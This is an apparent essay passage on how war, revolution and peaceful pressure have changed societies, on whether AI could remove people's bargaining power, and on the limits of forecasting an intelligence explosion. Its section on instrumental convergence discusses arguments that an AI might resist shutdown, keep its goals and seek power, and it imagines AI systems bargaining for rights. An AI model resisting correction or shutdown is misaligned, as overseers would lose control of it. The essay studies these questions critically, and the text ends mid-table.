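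Scott Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested this with data on every European state from 1100 to 1790. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that growth. Small states also survived better. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the upper quartile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the lower quartile.

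Abramson attributes this to trade. Before the French Revolution, a rich city could hire an army, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Many independent states formed where towns grew wealthy, and large states formed where towns were few. Since political independence might also have helped towns grow, Abramson looked at areas where chance variations in climate made it easier to grow cereals and so feed towns. Those areas split into more states.

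In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) answered him by matching his map data to 346 wars between states. They found that the probability of two randomly chosen places in Europe belonging to the same state rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790.

Both results can be true. Suppose a continent consists of ten states of equal size, so the probability that two random places share a state is 10 percent. Later, one state holds 60 percent of the land and twenty small ones divide the rest equally. The typical state has shrunk from 10 percent of the continent to 2 percent, yet the probability that two places share a state has risen to about 37 percent. Abramson described how the typical state changed, whereas Cederman and colleagues described how land was divided among states, which matters more for Tilly's claim about the great powers.

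States gained some of that land peacefully. Prussia grew mainly by conquest, but France gained somewhat more territory peacefully than by war between 1490 and the Revolution. States that had already gained land in wars tended to gain more in later ones, but when Cederman and colleagues compared each state only with its own past, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero. War clearly helped to build large states, but some of them might have formed without it.

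### War and the levelling of incomes

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that violent shocks have also been the main cause of large falls in inequality. He identifies four kinds of shock that have had this effect since the Stone Age: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions that transformed society, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1 percent received 19.9 percent of all income in 1938 and 6.4 percent in 1945. Bombing destroyed much of their property, while the wartime government limited dividends and rents and raised taxes. After the war, the American occupation broke up the family conglomerates and redistributed farmland.

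Scheidel finds that war strongly reduced inequality mainly where governments mobilised a large part of the population. Most wars before the modern era enriched the winners. He also includes epidemics among the causes of reduced inequality, so his argument does not show that conflict is necessary. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, labourers became scarce and many could demand higher wages.

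Inequality has also fallen in peacetime. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) cites estimates that the Gini coefficient for England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Britain fought colonial wars in this period, but none that mobilised the whole population. Historians dispute the Gini estimates, though several studies agree that inequality rose in the first half of the nineteenth century and fell later.

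Even where war reduced inequality, it was a terrible way to do it. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, and Scheidel warns readers who want more equality to consider how it might come about.

### The threat of revolution and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson think extending the vote explains much of the fall in inequality. They argue that a commitment problem, like the one that can lead states into preventive war, caused a rich elite to give the vote to people who were likely to tax it.

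In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise a revolt and the elite gives them nothing. Occasionally, perhaps after a lost war or an economic crash, the poor could overthrow the elite, though doing so would destroy part of the economy. The elite can try to prevent this by redistributing money or by giving the poor the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes.

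Suppose the average income is 100. Four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 25 each, while the elite earn 400 each. The government can tax at most 30 percent, because at higher rates people would move their work to where it could not be taxed, and it divides the revenue equally. At the maximum tax, a poor person keeps 17.5 and receives 30, which makes 47.5. A revolution would destroy 70 percent of the economy and leave each poor person with 37.5 a year. The poor would therefore prefer permanent redistribution to a revolution, and a revolution to their present 25.

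In a year of unrest, the elite can promise the full 30 percent. But the poor know the elite will stop paying when the unrest ends, so the promise is worth more to them if they expect unrest to return soon. The table is calculated as if people value income a year from now at 90 percent of the same income today. The middle column gives the steady yearly income that a poor person would value as much as the elite's promise.

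| Share of years in which the poor could revolt | Worth of the elite's promise, per year | Is it enough to prevent a revolution worth 37.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.3 | No, so the elite extends the vote |
| 50% | 37.4 | No, by a narrow margin |
| 80% | 43.5 | Yes, so the elite keeps power and pays |

Below about 51 percent, the elite has to share power. Each member still has 310 a year in a democracy but would lose everything in a revolution.

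Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies, oddly, that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because its recurring threat makes the elite's promises believable. They suggest this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state under Bismarck without giving parliament real power. Elites in Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote.

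Other British evidence also fits this pattern. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Reform Act of 1867 followed riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then grew from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

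Quotations like Grey's are weak evidence by themselves. A minister who wanted reform for other reasons might still have told a conservative parliament that it would prevent a revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore used revolutions in other countries to gauge the threat at home, since news of an uprising abroad could encourage the government's opponents and frighten its supporters.

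Across Europe from 1820 to 1938, one more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform that year. For a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would mean a chance of about 8.4 percent. The effect on the share of men with the vote was stronger in countries closer to the revolution. An unmeasured cause could explain these results, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that it would need 2.5 to 5.9 times the influence of all the factors they measured.

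They also allow the elite to repress the opposition, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out. The elite does so if repression costs it less than it would lose in a democracy. Their data support this indirectly, because more unequal countries, where the rich had more to lose from extending the vote, were less likely to extend it after a revolution abroad.

### Campaigns without weapons

People can force change without threatening a violent revolution. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or create a separate state. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and the violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns are still conflicts, because strikers and protesters accept losses to coerce the other side.

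Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that far more people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. A large crowd also includes relatives and neighbours of the police and soldiers, who may then refuse to attack it. In Manila in February 1986, huge crowds protected soldiers who had rebelled against Ferdinand Marcos. Troops sent against the rebels would not fire on the crowds, and Marcos fled the country after four days.

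The comparison may overstate the advantage of nonviolence, since people may turn to violence mainly where a government is too brutal for peaceful protest to work. Chenoweth later found that success had become rarer, with only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeding in the 2010s, though violent ones did even worse. She noted that recent movements were smaller on average and relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, which put more pressure on a government.

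### Change without conflict

Trade, which Abramson used to explain why small states survived, can also change institutions when rulers cooperate. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) compares European rulers to companies in a cartel. By recognising each other's borders, the rulers reduced competition between governments and could keep taxes high. If this is right, cooperation helped to create the modern system of states at taxpayers' expense, so peaceful change does not always benefit the people it affects.

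Ideas also cause social change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women gained the vote. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that ideas explain why poorer men gained the vote. People across Europe were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden did not become full democracies until about 1918. Aidt and Jensen tested the influence of ideas by counting each country's prominent liberal writers, at home and in exile, and found no clear effect on voting rights.

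Another explanation is that the parties were competing for votes. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a more radical reform than the one they had defeated the year before, perhaps hoping that the new voters would support them, but they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and were trying to shape it to their own advantage. On this view, pressure from outside Parliament caused the reform, and party politics shaped some of its details.

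Some important social changes have needed no conflict. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a disease that had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Bhutan is an exception even to the narrower claim that rulers give up power only under pressure. Its king gave up most of his power and the country elected its first parliament in 2008, although many of his subjects would have preferred him to go on ruling. Few kings have done the same, so the record supports the weaker claim that rulers seldom share power unless they would lose something by refusing.

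### If rulers no longer need people

Refusing to cooperate, as in a strike, gives people leverage only if someone needs their cooperation. For most of history, rulers and landowners needed it from ordinary people. The kings Tilly describes needed taxpayers, landowners after the Black Death needed labourers, and the governments that fought the world wars needed millions of soldiers.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. They write that citizens have bargaining power today because leaders need people for an economy and an army. If AI systems could do all the work, states and companies would lose their reason to care about ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse" in some oil-rich countries, where rulers can get money from oil and so have little reason to develop a population worth taxing. *By default,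 capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of their series, adds that such AI would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, markets and culture have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI replaces more of that participation, people could lose influence even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. Drago and Laine worry mostly about ordinary people losing out to those who control AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the powerful could lose control too, because a company or state that kept people in charge of its decisions might fall behind one that did not. They think preventing this would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

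In the numerical example above, AI would change the incentives to revolt in two opposite ways. Suppose a revolt can now fail, and that people who try and fail end up with nothing. Since success is worth 37.5, someone who earns 25 would join only if the chance of success were above 67 percent. If AI took that person's job and cut their income to 5, a 13 percent chance would be enough, so mass unemployment would make people more willing to revolt. But surveillance and armed robots could push the chance of success below 13 percent, and then the elite could safely leave people with 5. Cheaper repression would also make an elite facing unrest less likely to choose reform.

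Existing democracies would be less secure as well. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls in 1850, and fell to Louis Napoleon's coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson recount this history, but they assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, because doing so is usually difficult once parties have formed. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would make a coup like Louis Napoleon's easier.

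War would probably lose most of its levelling effect. Bombs would still destroy the property of the rich, but a government with an army of machines would have no conscripts to reward and less need to persuade the public that everyone was sharing the sacrifice. War might still build stronger states, because governments would still need resources to fight, but they would collect chips and electricity instead of recruits.

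### Replies to the argument

Some oil-rich countries look after their people. Drago and Laine discuss the work of Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who note that theories of oil wealth make opposite predictions about welfare. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil become generous when they fear being overthrown, as in Oman, where the state greatly expanded public services in the 1970s while fighting a rebellion. This is only partly reassuring, because rulers might stop being afraid if AI protected them. Norway, a more hopeful case, was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Working institutions can evidently survive a large windfall, though Norway's government still depends on its people for most of the work and much of its tax revenue.

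Supporting the poor could also become very cheap. If AI raised average income in the example from 100 to 1,000, a tax of less than 5 percent would give everybody 47.5, including people with no wages. An elite might pay that out of decency or to avoid trouble, but the poor would again be relying on a promise that the elite could break.

Other critics question how disempowerment would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that in gradual scenarios, AI tends to progress without interruption while people steadily lose power. But if the loss is gradual, people will still have jobs and votes for much of that time and could use them to interrupt the progress. Whether they would depends on their noticing in time and on rival countries being able to slow down together.

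In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society but think that the speed will depend on how fast people and organisations change. On their view, even very rapid laboratory progress would not quickly remove the need for workers and officials. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their leverage within months. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not require the loss to be fast.

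A slower pace would give people time to use their leverage, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests what they should ask for. Workers who expect AI to replace them are like the poor in a year of unrest, since they can make demands now but may never be able to again. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson stress that an elite can easily reverse redistribution once the threat of unrest subsides. A monthly payment could be reversed this way, so workers would do better to ask for things that are harder to take back, such as shares in the companies that own the AI systems, or laws under which AI used by the police and army must refuse illegal orders. If those systems did refuse, they could have the same effect as the soldiers who refused orders in Manila in 1986. Nobody knows whether such protections would hold against a government that no longer needed its citizens.

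A ruler who replaced every worker and soldier with AI could come to depend on AI instead, and systems with goals of their own might use that position to bargain. The proposals to give AI systems property and contract rights resemble the extension of the franchise, since both aim to make peace more attractive than revolt to a group that others depend on. Such bargaining could bring about social change through the threat of conflict, but people might not benefit from it.

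### Whether the two views contradict each other

The two views mostly answer different questions, so both could be right. Those who fear a war over AI ask whether a rapid shift in power would lead to fighting, while conflict theorists ask how fighting and other kinds of struggle affect a society. A race to build superintelligence might start a war, and the survivors might then create institutions to prevent another, as governments did when they founded the United Nations in 1945.

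The views do differ on what the absence of conflict would mean. Someone who mainly fears war would see a quiet world after an intelligence explosion as a success. Dahrendorf would have asked whether people agreed with their rulers or only feared the police. He believed force could keep a society quiet only for a limited time, but the mechanisms of lock-in could remove that limit.

None of this is a reason to welcome a war over AI. Wars brought ordinary people concessions mainly when governments needed them to fight and work. A war between machines could kill as many people without giving the survivors anything to bargain with. Strikes, protests and election campaigns have a better record and do much less harm. They depend on the same leverage, so people who want to use them to decide how AI is governed have a better chance of succeeding while employers and governments still need their work.

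## What can and cannot be known about the outcome in advance

People can use that leverage well only if they have some idea of what they want to bring about or prevent. Several writers argue that nobody can foresee what an intelligence explosion would lead to. They give different reasons, and most leave room for some kinds of forecast.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper gave the most general argument against predicting the outcome in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. He thought the same limit applied to machines, since a computer cannot give its future results before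 working them out. If AI systems made decades of discoveries within months, events would depend much more on knowledge that nobody has today.

Yet people can sometimes foresee the effects of knowledge they lack. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum for the British government on how an atomic bomb might work. They estimated that it would need about one kilogram of uranium-235, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and nobody in 1940 knew how to produce even one kilogram. But they foresaw that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and that the best response to an enemy who had one would be to threaten to retaliate with another. This is a single success chosen with hindsight, so it shows only that such foresight is possible.

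Popper rejected unconditional social predictions, such as Marx's prediction of a classless society, but he accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

His argument also counts against confident reassurance. The claim that no discovery will ever let a state find all of its enemy's submarines is also a prediction about future knowledge, and it needs a physical law or some other firm limit to support it.

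### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim about AI in particular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but by 1993 their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future that was quite close. He compared this to an opaque wall across the future. The usual argument for this view is that predicting what an agent will do takes at least as much intelligence as the agent has.

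In the same paper, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also expected laws against developing it to fail, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* describes the limit on prediction less starkly, saying that events after the change are "intrinsically less knowable" than those after earlier technological advances. This claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't specify how much less anyone could know.

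Some parts of a conflict over AI would be easier to forecast than others. A government that attacked its rival to prevent an intelligence explosion would do so before the explosion had gone far, and the people making the decision would have familiar fears and interests. Forecasters can reason about them much as they reason about other governments in a crisis. Whether the conflict would last is harder to forecast, because that would depend on what happened afterwards, when the parties might be AI systems or might rely on them for every important decision.

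How much people could understand after that point also depends on the kind of superintelligence. Vinge distinguished a mind that resembles ours but runs much faster from one that is better in kind. At a million times human speed, a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, but people could in principle follow its reasoning if they had enough time. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran, and people might likewise be unable to understand a mind that is better in kind.

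### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who cannot predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict their result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a game between the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player cannot predict either player's moves, and would guess the same move for both, but can still predict that Kasparov will probably win, because he wants to win and is very good at chess.

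Chess ratings show how strong such a prediction can be. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, and a player needs 2500 to become a grandmaster. Against an opponent rated 2500, the rating formula gives him about 88 percent of the points, with a draw counting as half a point.

One reader of the essay replied that this is not strange, since a thermostat works the same way. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The comparison is a good one. In both cases, the forecaster has to know what the system aims at and that it is capable enough to achieve it.

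Developers shape a superintelligent AI's goals only indirectly, so they may not know what those goals are. If they don't, a forecast that the AI will achieve its goals tells people little about their own future. The forecast still suggests that people would probably lose a conflict with a far more capable AI over something it wanted.

The method also fails when the parties are evenly matched. In the 2018 world chess championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve of their regular games, and nobody could have named the winner with confidence beforehand. The same would be true of a war between two states, or two AI systems, with similar abilities. Lasting conflict is most likely between evenly matched parties, so the winners of the longest conflicts would be the hardest to predict.

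Some contests give the better player no advantage. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Ord similarly writes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. Much of the dispute over nuclear deterrence is about whether a more capable attacker would have any advantage over a state that needs only to leave it in some doubt.

### Small differences with large effects

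Extending the curve of measured AI progress is also hard to do reliably. Growth near the threshold for an explosion is extremely sensitive to small differences, as Ord stresses, and measurements of intelligence are rough. The table below uses the earlier growth equation, with capability starting at 1 and the constant k set to 1 per year.

| Years from now | Capability if r = 0.9 | Capability if r = 1 | Capability if r = 1.1 |
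|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

After one year the highest and lowest figures differ by only about 10 percent. METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup was 1.5 to 2.8, so with measurements that imprecise we could not distinguish these curves until they had already separated.

Ord shows that even perfect measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Let f(A) be the rate of progress when capability is A. The time needed to climb from today's level to infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, or ∫ 1/f(A) dA. Whether this sum is finite depends on f at levels that no system has reached. For example, the sum is finite if f is proportional to A × (log A)², but infinite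 if f is proportional to A × log A, in which case capability grows extremely fast without ever having a vertical asymptote. A year of slow progress doesn't rule out an explosion either, because faster progress later could make up for it.

Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent. If the rates kept rising by 10 points a month, capability would still be finite at every date, though an economist using only the standard equation might take them as a sign of growth towards infinity. He therefore treats a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests watching how r changes and how far companies can shorten each round of improvement. Governments could require companies to report the length of those rounds.

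Forecasts for the next few months are still possible. People could observe a burst of rapid progress as it happened, but they could not safely infer from it how far progress would go.

Some systems are so sensitive to small errors that no amount of intelligence could predict their details for long. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. A superintelligence that measured the position a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine more bounces. But as another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out, anyone can predict that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A chaotic process can therefore have a predictable end if every path leads there.

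### Why wars are hard to foresee

Wars were hard to predict long before AI. The political scientist Erik Gartzke offered an explanation in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), building on Fearon's theory that states fight when they fail to reach a bargain. If both sides could foresee how a war would go, they would usually settle on similar terms without fighting. Anything they can both see, such as the size of their armies, therefore affects the terms they settle on. Wars start because of things that at least one side cannot see, and outside researchers usually cannot see them either. In a statistical model of war, these hidden causes fall into the error term, the part of the outcome that the measured causes leave unexplained.

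Suppose state A proposes how to divide $100 with state B, which can accept or fight for the whole sum. Each has an even chance of winning. War would cost A $10 and B either $5 or $25, with equal probability, but only B knows which. If A offers $45, B always accepts and A keeps $55. If A offers $25, B accepts only if war would cost it $25. Half the time A keeps $75, and half the time it fights a war from which it expects to net $40, for an average of $57.50. A therefore offers $25, and the chance of war is 50 percent.

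Now suppose A builds up its army until everyone knows it would win 70 percent of the time. By the same calculation, A lowers its offer from $25 to $5, and the chance of war is still 50 percent. An observer who measured the change in military power perfectly could predict the new offer but would be no better at predicting whether the two states would fight.

Gartzke's argument applies best to wars caused by private information. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state attacked even though both sides knew everything about each other's strength. Such a war should be easier to foresee, and an intelligence explosion could cause one. But governments would have to judge a rival's secret research from outside, so private information would still matter a great deal. Gartzke also accepted that researchers can estimate how often states in given circumstances go to war, even if they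 cannot predict which crises will lead to war.

AI might help states avoid some of these wars by reducing misperception and miscalculation, as Rendall and colleagues mention. If both governments trusted the same accurate forecast of a war's course, they would often settle instead of fighting. In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will fight in a given year, because the information needed is too vast and too much depends on interactions that nobody can observe. He compares the task to naming next week's winning lottery number. An AI could still estimate a probability, but wars between great powers are so rare that people would struggle to tell a good estimate from a misleading one.

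### What people mean by the outcome

Experts also disagree about what they are trying to predict. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person dropped out because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

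Conitzer concluded that the members had different scenarios in mind. If self-improvement did not fizzle out, he thinks the result could be at any of three levels:

- **Digital.** AI becomes far better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, but acts on the physical world only through today's kinds of connection.
- **Physical.** AI runs factories, builds robots and perhaps launches probes, for reasons that people can still understand.
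- **Incomprehensible.** AI understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp, so they see things changing without knowing what is happening.

At the incomprehensible level, people could not understand the choices an AI wanted to consult them about, much as a dog could not understand whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer is less sure than some people that human beings can eventually understand anything, which would rule this level out. He imagines an alien that could calculate the result of any experiment with everyday objects but had so little feel for them that it would never think of the wheel. He knows of no good way to argue that one level is more likely than another.

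This makes it hard to combine expert opinions. Suppose one expert is thinking of the digital level and puts the chance of lasting conflict at 10 percent, while another is thinking of the physical level and puts it at 60 percent. The average, 35 percent, is not an estimate for either level. The two experts may agree about both levels and differ only in which one they assumed.

Fearon also doubts that anyone can constructively define "superintelligence." He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition. He argues that without any limits on what AI might do, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary.

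Rendall and colleagues are right to reply that what is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. But their example, the history of viruses, also shows that forecasters who lack the right concepts need a record of past cases. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors could predict how smallpox would spread, and even prevent it, because they had seen it many times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so forecasters have neither a good concept of one nor a record of past cases. Fearon's advice to begin with what a superintelligence could not do is more useful than his complaint about the definition.

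### Limits on any intelligence

Physical law gives the firmest forecasts. For example, a superintelligence will not send messages faster than light. Fearon adds limits from mathematics. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can turn everyone's preferences into a collective ranking while always meeting a few modest fairness conditions, so no AI will find one. Another theorem rules out a general procedure that always gives people a reason to state their preferences honestly. An AI mediator could therefore help rivals negotiate, but it could not guarantee honest answers to every question.

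Growth also has physical limits. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed that sunlight in about 13 years. Growth could continue in space, but Ord points out that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. Repeated bursts of growth could keep a conflict going, as argued earlier, but they could not continue for long if each needed much more energy than the last.

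Limits on computation are less certain. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining sensor data well enough to find every nuclear weapon is intractable for any computer. Such results usually concern the hardest version of a problem, and an attacker might face an easier one. Even firm limits are little help in predicting who would win a war, since armies can do enormous damage while staying far below those limits.

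### Aims that are useful for almost any goal

A forecaster who does not know an AI's final goal might still predict what would help achieve it. Steve Omohundro set out this idea, called **instrumental convergence**, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it further. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources.

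On his website, Yudkowsky illustrates why an agent would keep its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, Gandhi would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. A mind able to rewrite itself precisely would have the same reason not to change its goals.

A simple count shows why an AI might resist shutdown. Suppose it can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour each of the ten outcomes, there is a nine in ten chance that staying on is better for that goal. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind.

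The count assumes that the AI's goal is random, but developers try to train systems that accept correction. If they succeed even partly, the one outcome in ten could be much more likely than the count suggests. Even for random goals, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow could show only a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep one's present desires and to keep options open. His *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) found no general tendency to acquire resources or to improve oneself. Salib's argument that an AI might fear its own successor is another reason to doubt a general tendency toward self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

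Rendall and colleagues also compare instrumental convergence with neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power and security whatever else they want. The comparison is a reason for caution, because states differ a great deal in how they seek security. Costa Rica, for example, abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. Instrumental convergence is also more useful for predicting what parties will want than whether they will fight for it. Two agents that want more resources can trade, and each has a reason to avoid a war that might destroy it.

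### Competition as a guide

Competition lets forecasters predict some results without knowing what each party wants. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt at such a forecast. He assumes that people learn to emulate human brains on computers, then uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out what follows. If an emulated worker earns $10 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour, owners can profit by making more copies, and they will keep doing so until the wage falls close to $1. Hanson also expects most emulations to be copies of a small number of very productive people.

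AI has developed differently, so the condition in Hanson's forecast has not been met. His reasoning about wages still applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply, but only if many owners compete. A single owner could make fewer copies and keep prices high. Competition also takes time to drive wages down, and an intelligence explosion might change the technology again before that happens.

Forecasters can narrow down the possible outcomes of a conflict by looking for arrangements that no party could improve on by acting alone, since other arrangements are unlikely to last. More than one such arrangement may exist. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, for example, either both players start recursive self-improvement or neither does, and a forecaster has to know what each player expects of the other to predict which will happen.

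### Conditional forecasts

A **conditional forecast** predicts what follows if a stated condition holds, without claiming that it will hold. Some conditional forecasts predict only the direction of a change. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that as the number of competitors grows, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows. If quality is random and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected gap between the top two falls from 1/3 with two competitors to 1/10 with nine, while the best one's expected lead over the average rises from about 0.17 to 0.4. Whether the gap between the top two shrinks depends on how quality is distributed. If it follows an exponential curve, with a few competitors far above the rest, the expected gap stays the same as more join.

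Other conditional forecasts include a probability. A reader commenting on *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimated the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at below 10 percent if only one country has superintelligence. Someone could accept this estimate without having a view on whether that condition will ever be met.

A fuller example would apply if the United States or China were known to be making AI progress at ten times the pace of 2026 and the other were at least three months behind. The prediction is that within a year the country that is behind will seriously damage the leader's AI chips, data or models through sabotage. Since sabotage is often secret, an act counts only if, within two years, a government or independent investigators identify who was responsible.

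The probabilities in the table are illustrative judgements, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened. The last column applies if the two states have an agreement that lets inspectors check how the leader uses its systems.

| Step | No agreement | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The state that is behind believes the lead will soon become lasting and dangerous | 50% | 25% |
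| It believes sabotage could delay the leader long enough to matter | 50% | 50% |
| It chooses sabotage over bargaining or simply trying to catch up | 60% | 30% |
| The sabotage does serious damage, and investigators identify who did it | 70% | 70% |
| All four | 11% | 3% |

The probability of the first step can reasonably be put well below 100 percent, because IAPS treats China's expectation of near-total disempowerment as a premise with arguments on both sides, and a government that shared the commenter's view of decisive advantage would have less to fear. The second step is uncertain because software is easy to copy and hard to destroy. The third step has a probability above 50 percent when there is no agreement, because states have carried out covert sabotage before, as with Stuxnet.

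An open attack would be much less likely. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. If the chance of choosing an open attack at the third step were 3 percent, the overall chance of one would be about half of 1 percent.

The 11 percent figure is very sensitive to the estimates behind it. If all four probabilities in that column were 20 percentage points lower, the result would be about 2 percent, and if they were all 20 points higher, it would be about 35 percent. The comparison between the columns is less sensitive, because the agreement cuts the risk to a quarter whatever the second and fourth probabilities are, as long as they are the same in both columns. Forecasters can therefore be quite unsure how likely sabotage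 is and still have reason to think that inspections would reduce it.

States that sign such an agreement, however, may already trust each other more than states that do not, and would then be less likely to resort to sabotage even without inspectors. To estimate the effect of the agreement itself, a forecaster has to compare states that are similar in other ways.

The forecast also does not give the overall chance of sabotage. If the condition had a 20 percent chance of coming true without an agreement, the chance of sabotage by this route would be about 2 percent. The figures are least reliable towards the end of the year, when the leader would have made almost a decade's worth of progress at the 2026 pace.

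Nobody could extend the table far enough to show whether the sabotage would go on for decades. The early steps depend on how governments respond to a threatening rival, and history has many examples of that. Later steps would depend on the goals and abilities of AI systems that do not yet exist, and on whether people were still making the decisions.

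## How well AI progress and war have been forecast

The probabilities in the sabotage example were illustrative. Real estimates deserve trust only if people who make similar ones have often been right. Many predictions about AI can now be checked, but hardly anyone has a record of predicting wars between great powers, because such wars have been so rare.

### AI capabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests to predict world events. They spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, as the Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. The rules encouraged them to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

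The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. A later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
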